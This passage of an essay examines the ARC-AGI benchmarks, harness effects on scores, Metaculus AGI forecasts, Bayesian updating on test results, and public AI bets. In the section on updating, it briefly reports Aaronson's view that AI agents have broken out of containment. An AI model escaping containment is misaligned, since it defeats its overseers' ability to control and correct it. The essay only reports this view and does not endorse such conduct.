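Several features were meant to block memorization. Every puzzle has its own rule, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. People made most of the puzzles by hand, because if a program had generated them, a solver could have reverse-engineered it. Chollet also kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret.

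The puzzles contain no words or real-world objects. They rely on knowledge that Chollet thought people have almost from birth, such as that objects persist, how to count to about ten, and what symmetry looks like. A high score therefore shows little about the kind of common sense that the trophy sentence requires. The first evidence that people could solve every puzzle was also weak. Chollet relied on three people with high IQs, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them.

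One of Chollet's requirements for a good test of intelligence was that it should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new practice data at will. This requirement later caused trouble for his own test.

### The record by version

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which tests companies' models and runs public contests with prize money. The table gives an early and a later score for each version. The puzzle sets and computing limits differed between scores, so the scores show the trend only roughly.

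| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind pairs of grids | About 20%, 2020 contest | 87.5%, o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several steps or rules | 24.03%, 2025 contest | 91.25%, 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play a game without being told the rules | 0.51%, best model at launch | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

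The language models GPT-3 and GPT-4o scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and 5% in 2024, respectively. Then OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the training puzzles, which Chollet had published for that purpose, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

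ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but required longer chains of reasoning, and the average time people took rose from about 30 seconds to about 300. Nobody came near the contest's 85% target in 2025. A year later Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Contest programs had to run offline on limited hardware. Commercial models, which face no such limits, had passed 85% earlier. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026.

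ARC Prize itself suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like these, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle will probably resemble one the model has practiced. In its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize says it believes this happened with both earlier versions, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the puzzles' number code for colors in its reasoning (3 for green, for instance) although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

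That is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that it had practiced on millions of invented ones, because the public puzzles and their color code had been online since 2019. But if ARC Prize is right, the test did not meet the requirement Chollet had set in 2019, because people could generate as much practice data as they wanted.

### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. ARC Prize designed the games to be unlike existing ones and kept out letters, numbers and familiar symbols.

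These games come closer than any earlier test in this record to testing two of the gaps Russell named. A player has to discover what the keys do, much as Russell's robot would have to discover what its motors can do. The levels also require a little cumulative learning. But the games test both abilities on a very small scale. A game takes most people a few minutes, and what they learn in one is of no use in the next.

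The score compares the player's moves with those of people seeing the game for the first time. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for playing these games, explains that using more moves than the human baseline brings a quadratic penalty. If *h* is the baseline's number of moves on a completed level and *a* is the program's, the program's credit for that level is roughly

(*h* / *a*)² if *a* is larger than *h*, and 1 otherwise

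Later levels count for more in the score. A program that finished every level but always needed 26% more moves than the baseline would score about 63%, so a score of 63% doesn't necessarily mean that a program failed a third of the games.

### The same model, two scores

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model remembers and which tools it has. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI blamed the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the score puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics.

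*OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, details the complaint. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and to summarize old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

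OpenAI has a good case. People playing a game remember why they made their last move, and nobody would test them by making them forget their plan after each one.

ARC Prize uses a standard harness to give every model the same minimal interface and make scores comparable. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He admitted that letting each company use its own settings might make comparisons less even.

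OpenAI compared its 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored in ARC Prize's own testing. The two scores are hard to compare because OpenAI used a different harness and apparently tested on the public games, since 13.3% was Sol's standard score on those.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. The "provider adapter" preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long records. These figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

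| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

With the standard harness, Astra did much worse when it reasoned less. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The most likely explanation is that the standard harness made Astra redo work it had already done.

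Constantin is right that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed two harnesses. But her title goes too far, because the adapter gives the model only its own earlier work, and Sol had reached just 38.3% with similar help.

Other harnesses contribute more of the method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, although the team reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. Some of the credit for that score belongs to the people who designed the procedure.

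The choice of harness can change which model comes first. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. It seems best to report both numbers, because the score with an adapter measures how well a model plays when it can keep its train of thought, and the score without one measures how well it plays with only the notes it chose to write down.

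### Fewer moves than the median person

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it learned the games as it played. Luck can't explain the result, because ARC Prize had checked that a program pressing random keys for a million steps would not pass any level after the first.

The comparison is with a typical first-time player, not the best one, and it counts only moves. A model can consider any number of plans before each move without lowering its score, and the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. Most importantly, the comparison leaves out what the player learned before the game. Chollet's definition concerns all the experience and built-in knowledge behind a skill, and Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Astra was more efficient in moves than most people, but move efficiency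 is only part of what Chollet set out to measure.

### What the contest winners built

The contest systems raise the same difficulty. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand, so by Chollet's reasoning much of the intelligence was theirs. In 2024 the best teams used *test-time training*, in which a model trains further on a puzzle's own examples before answering. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private puzzles rose that year from 33% to 55.5%. NVIDIA's winning team of 2025 combined test-time training, which is the learning from a few examples that Chollet wanted, with large numbers of artificial puzzles, which build skill through practice.

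*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems of 2026. For the grid puzzles, several copies of a language model write and test programs, and another process inspects and revises the answers. For the games, each copy tries a short series of moves to test a guess about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files that it can consult later. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

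This looks much like the ability Chollet defined. In 2019 he attributed intelligence to the part of a system that writes programs, and only skill to the programs themselves. Frieder's system learns each game without any training on it. But it starts from a model with 176 billion parameters, and one submission in each contest used a version that Frieder had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. He credits the result to many separate design choices, which were made by people.

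Some researchers limit the prior experience instead. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles and argues that the benchmark is still far from solved for systems with so little data. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. If Chollet's definition is right, these lower scores could show more intelligence than a commercial model's 95%. The leaderboard reports cost but not prior experience, so it can't be used to check this.

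In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a search program that has no neural network and costs almost nothing to run. The program relies on pattern-matchers that its makers built in, so it too starts with a good deal of human knowledge, and its score doesn't guarantee efficient learning either.

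It is also unclear how far success at these puzzles carries over to other learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. In 2019, Chollet said benchmarks should show a statistical relationship with success at real-world tasks. ARC Prize points out that scores on the first two versions of the test rose just as reasoning models and coding agents became useful. That is encouraging, but two cases are too few to establish a statistical relationship.

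### Did each new version move the goalposts?

ARC Prize does fairly well on the three-question check for revised standards. On December 6, 2024, two weeks before o3 passed ARC-AGI-1, it admitted the test's main flaw, which was that a large fraction of the puzzles gave little useful signal about general intelligence. It also said it planned to release ARC-AGI-2 the next year. When it announced the o3 result, it had not yet released ARC-AGI-2, but it said that work had already begun on ARC-AGI-3, which would have a different format.

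Chollet also called o3's score a "genuine breakthrough" and said o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen. He denied that it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and said he had repeated all year that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI".

Chollet had described the test more boldly before the pass. Earlier that month, he and his colleagues had called ARC-AGI the most important unsolved AI benchmark because it sought to measure "the essence of intelligence". Anyone who had read only that description would have expected a pass to mean more than Chollet allowed afterward, although a test can measure part of that essence without proving that a system has all of it.

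He also explained o3's success in a way that protected his earlier view that language models retrieve memorized procedures and can't combine them into new ones. He suggested that o3 was different because it searched for new procedures while answering, though he admitted that this was speculation. The explanation would be suspicious if the score were the only evidence for it, but ARC Prize has since reported that models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, which supports him.

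ARC Prize decided in advance that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched human efficiency, on average, across all the private games the first time it saw them. Astra came within a tenth of a point of that standard on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%. Both used an adapter. ARC Prize acknowledged that Astra had surpassed the human baseline. The grand prize in the separate contest, which has its own secret games and limits hardware, was still unclaimed in December, when the winner scored 72.56%.

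But the ability under test did change. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to find its own goal, and *Definitional alignment* notes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. ARC Prize could answer that people learn unexplained games easily, and that it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. That definition is broad enough to justify almost any new test that people can pass.

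ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". Each new version of the test will show a gap, because its makers look for tasks that current models fail. A low first score is therefore good evidence that some gap remains, but poor evidence of its size. The time each version lasted is better evidence of size. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. Models scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within about fifteen months, and Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in less than six.

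The aim is testable only if some result could show that the gap had closed. Chollet described one in 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once making tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". This standard is demanding and depends on how hard people look for such tasks, but machines could meet it.

ARC-AGI-4 may depart from that standard. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch it in early 2027 and to test what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that need genuinely new ideas. ARC Prize had already written in its ARC-AGI-3 report that machines were far from producing paradigm-shifting innovation. But most people never produce any either. ARC-AGI-4 will keep the comparison with ordinary humans that Chollet started from if untrained people can solve the new tasks, but will replace it if only exceptional people can.

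## What a passed test should do to a forecast

ARC Prize could release new puzzles once machines had passed the old ones. Forecasters can't change their standard this way, because a prediction of when AI will reach some level needs one that stays fixed until the predicted date. Some forecasters used proxy tests as that standard.

### A forecast made of four tests

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts and scores them. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a user called Anthony asked for the date of the first "weakly general" AI, and about 1,800 people have given an answer. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early wording of the question. One system has to do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

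1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande, on which people also score 90% or more.
3. Do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The system must work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. In 2016 this took a score of 600.
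4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees in the game. This rule stops developers from simply combining four specialized programs.

Separate AI systems have met at least two of the criteria, if we read them generously. A fine-tuned system reached 91.2% on WinoGrande in 2021, and GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025. A score of 600 on school mathematics should be easy for models that perform at gold-medal level in olympiads, but outsiders would struggle to check that a model trained on much of the web has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted every criterion except the Atari game as met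 by February 2026.

Metaculus still listed the question as open in the second half of 2026. It can resolve when someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, or when developers credibly state that an existing system can meet them. In a dispute, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses would vote. Developers have little reason to test their best model on an old Atari game under these exact conditions, so the forecast depends partly on whether anyone will run the test.

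That may be why the median forecast, the date by which forecasters think the event is as likely as not, moved later while models were improving. The prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. People betting in it gave the Atari game and the single-system rule as reasons to bet against. In early 2025 the Metaculus median was 2026. It moved to April 2027 that September, to October 2027 a month later, and to June 23, 2028 by June 2026. Later that year it came forward to September 3, 2027.

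whybyfire's blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and of Agent57, a program that plays Atari games. That is too generous, because neither program could do what the other did. But the complaint is partly right, because a reader who sees the median forecast move two years later will probably conclude that AI has slowed down, when the forecasters may only have changed their minds about the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

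Two older questions had a worse problem, because nobody could score the forecasts. Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) was about whether the next Winograd contest would bring significant progress, and forecasters put the chance at 33%. Anthony (2018), in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema*, asked for the best score in the contest after that, and the forecast was 88.7. Both questions resolved as ambiguous, probably because the organizers never held another contest after 2016. RoBERTa had scored 90.1% on the standard sentences by the end of 2019, so 88.7 was about right as a forecast of what machines could do, but Anthony had asked about the result of a contest.

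### How much one pass is worth

Even when a test has a clear result, a forecaster still has to decide how far the result should change her mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Let *A* be the claim that a system has the ability:

odds of *A* after a pass = odds of *A* before × *P*(pass | *A*) / *P*(pass | not *A*)

The fraction on the right, the *likelihood ratio*, compares how often systems with the ability pass with how often systems without it pass.

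Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has common sense, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. She believes systems with common sense pass the test 95% of the time and systems without it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so a pass raises the odds to 2.04, a probability of about 67%. Now suppose shortcuts let 80% of the systems without common sense pass. The ratio falls to 1.19, so a pass raises the odds only to 0.51, a probability of about 34%.

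The forecaster has changed only her estimate here of how often a system without the ability passes the test. People who inferred common sense from a score usually left this premise unstated. Researchers can't measure the rate directly, because they have no collection of systems known to lack common sense. Experiments that hide part of the question, like those on damaged Winograd sentences, give a rough idea of how much a system can do with cues alone.

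If she can't tell which of the two rates is right and gives them equal weight, she should use their average, 50%, and a pass raises her estimate to about 45%. She should then lower it to 34% if a later study finds widespread shortcuts, or raise it to 67% if the study rules them out. So it is reasonable to examine a test after a machine has passed it and to lower one's estimate if the test turns out to be weak. In this example, though, her estimate stays above the 30% she started with.

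Failing is stronger evidence than passing in both versions of the example. If 20% of systems without the ability pass, a failure lowers her estimate from 30% to about 3%. If 80% pass, a failure lowers it to about 10%.

In the example, a system either has common sense or lacks it. But abilities come in degrees, so a forecaster would assign probabilities to several levels of ability, and a pass would mostly rule out the lowest ones.

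### Several passes with one cause

Language models passed many tests, and it is tempting to multiply the odds by 4.75 for each one. That is correct only if the tests are independent, meaning that a system without the ability is no more likely to pass the second test because it passed the first. Otherwise the likelihood ratio for the second pass is

*P*(second pass | *A*, first pass) / *P*(second pass | not *A*, first pass)

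Suppose one in ten systems without common sense is so good at word association that it passes every language test, and each of the others has a one-in-nine chance of passing any given test by luck. Then 20% of systems without common sense still pass any given test. But half of those that pass one are good associators, so 56% of them pass a second. The second ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.56, or about 1.7, and the third is barely above 1.

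| Tests passed | Belief if the tests are independent | Belief if some systems share a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 91% | 78% |
| 3 | 98% | 78% |

After the second pass, further passes on the same kind of test barely raise her belief. Only a test on which word association doesn't help can raise it much further.

The real tests weren't independent either, since GLUE reused material from several of the others. Metaculus's four criteria are more independent, because it is hard to think of a shortcut that would help with pronouns, a mathematics exam and an Atari game. But one body of web text could still contain Winograd answers, SAT questions and a written guide to all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

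### Updating too much and too little

One mistake is to cross a gap off the list after a pass. In the formula, this means assuming that a system without the ability could not have passed. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if machines still lack common sense, fixing this will delay human-level AI by ten years. She gives a 30% chance that they already have it, so the expected delay is seven years. A pass should cut that to 3.3 years if shortcuts are rare, but only to 6.6 if they are common. If she crosses the gap off, she cuts the expected delay to zero and moves her forecast seven years earlier, when the evidence may have justified only a few months.

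The opposite mistake is to refuse to update at all. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even his most skeptical colleagues in computer science would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment or solved major mathematical problems. He thinks both have now happened, and he objects to the "neverending shell game" in which people say that nobody ever doubted AI would reach the latest milestone and that they will pay attention when it reaches the next one.

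Bayes' rule supports his complaint, because a forecaster's belief before a test has to equal the average of her possible beliefs after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the first example above, the chance of a pass is 42.5%, and

0.425 × 67% + 0.575 × 3% ≈ 30%

If failing a test would have lowered a forecaster's estimate that a system has an ability, passing it has to raise that estimate. She can leave it unchanged only if she believes that systems without the ability pass as often as systems with it, in which case earlier failures weren't evidence either. A critic who spent years citing low scores can't consistently treat a high score as meaningless unless she has learned that newer systems can pass in a way older ones couldn't. Even then, she should usually raise her estimate a little.

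A forecaster who expected an AI system to pass a test needn't change her views much when it does. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten predictions about what AI would do by the end of the year. The author thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing half of the tasks and about a 20% chance of managing each of the others. Success at the less likely tasks should change her views more, and because she wrote the numbers down, readers can check whether it did.

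Solving an open mathematical problem also has a higher likelihood ratio than a benchmark score, at least for the abilities that mathematics requires.

### A wager on five pictures

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Nobody can hold them to a standard they haven't stated. Some people on both sides of the argument have done better by betting.

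In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon learn to combine the parts of a description correctly, an ability called *compositionality*. DALL-E 2, then the newest model, tended to include everything in the prompt but combine it wrongly, for instance by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the prompt asked for it on a fox. Vitor thought truly solving this was as hard as solving AI itself.

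As Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts, Alexander and his opponent agreed on five prompts, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. A model would get ten tries at each. Alexander would win if, by June 1, 2025, at least three of the prompts had each produced a picture that was right in every detail. Another writer, Gwern, would settle disputes.

| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who judged |
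|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, later cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Fixed prompts didn't prevent arguments over the result. Alexander announced that he had won his bet after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His readers objected, and professional graders at Surge AI, a data-labeling company, accepted only the picture of a cat in a top hat. The graders thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the red basketball was too orange. Alexander withdrew the claim. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave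 a 90% chance that a model would satisfy the graders in 2023, but none did.

The terms were also easier than they look. An image generator that got each prompt right in only one picture out of ten would probably have won the bet. It would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries at a prompt, and about a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more of the five prompts. GPT-4o far exceeded the terms by getting all five prompts right on the first try. A model with a one-in-ten success rate would do that once in 100,000 attempts.

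In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers might have trained on them, by accident or by making extra training examples based on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five new characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row, and within an hour he had half a dozen such failures.

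Marcus had already made this objection in June 2022, when he told Alexander that what mattered was whether the general kind of failure persisted, regardless of how models did on particular prompts. Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, also asked how well the bet measured image understanding, even though he expected Alexander to win. Alexander reported that GPT-4o failed a longer prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. He thinks people and models both lose track of long descriptions and differ only in degree.

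GPT-4o was clearly better than DALL-E 2, as Marcus acknowledges, so someone who had doubted that this type of system could ever combine parts reliably should have moved much closer to Alexander's view. But the new failures are evidence against full mastery, and they count for more than the results on the old prompts because nobody could have trained a system on the new ones. Marcus also predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, so his view can be checked then, though people may disagree about what counts as "easy".

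### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made a more demanding bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten separate systems would not count. The tasks are:

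- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
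- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The loser of the bet gives money to a charity that the winner chooses. Marcus would give $2,000 and Brundage would give $20,000. At these stakes the bet is fair only if Brundage has about a 91% chance of winning. In January 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

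These are mostly whole tasks, closer to the long and open-ended tests that Davis and Morgenstern wanted after the Winograd challenge. As with those tests, people have to judge the results. Marcus and Brundage gave a panel broad discretion, and months to decide if necessary. After announcing the bet, they also reworded the proof task, which Davis had devised, because the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to it. They narrowed it to 20 papers from different fields that rely only on results already in formal libraries. The system has to get all 20 right.

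A Brundage win would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as both men agreed in advance. A Marcus win would be much weaker evidence that AI lacks it, because three of the tasks call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still be one short of the eight it needs, and almost everyone alive would fail for the same reason. A system with general intelligence might therefore fail the bet's test, which is the opposite of the Winograd challenge's weakness.

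By September 2026 the two men still had more than a year to wait. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved looked to be "approximately zero". According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he had earlier predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. His count is one party's view, the judges haven't ruled, and it looks too low. The day after he wrote, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on games it had never seen, and AI systems have helped to produce computer-checked proofs of advanced mathematics. Both results are well beyond zero, though they cover only simple grid games and a few chosen proofs, short of the "almost any new video game" and 20 out of 20 papers that the tasks require.

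Litt's own bet grew out of a thread he posted in March 2025 to counter what he saw as inflated predictions about AI. He wagered that AI would not write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he has conceded. A good paper was exactly what he doubted AI could produce, so he could not argue that the bet had tested a poor proxy.
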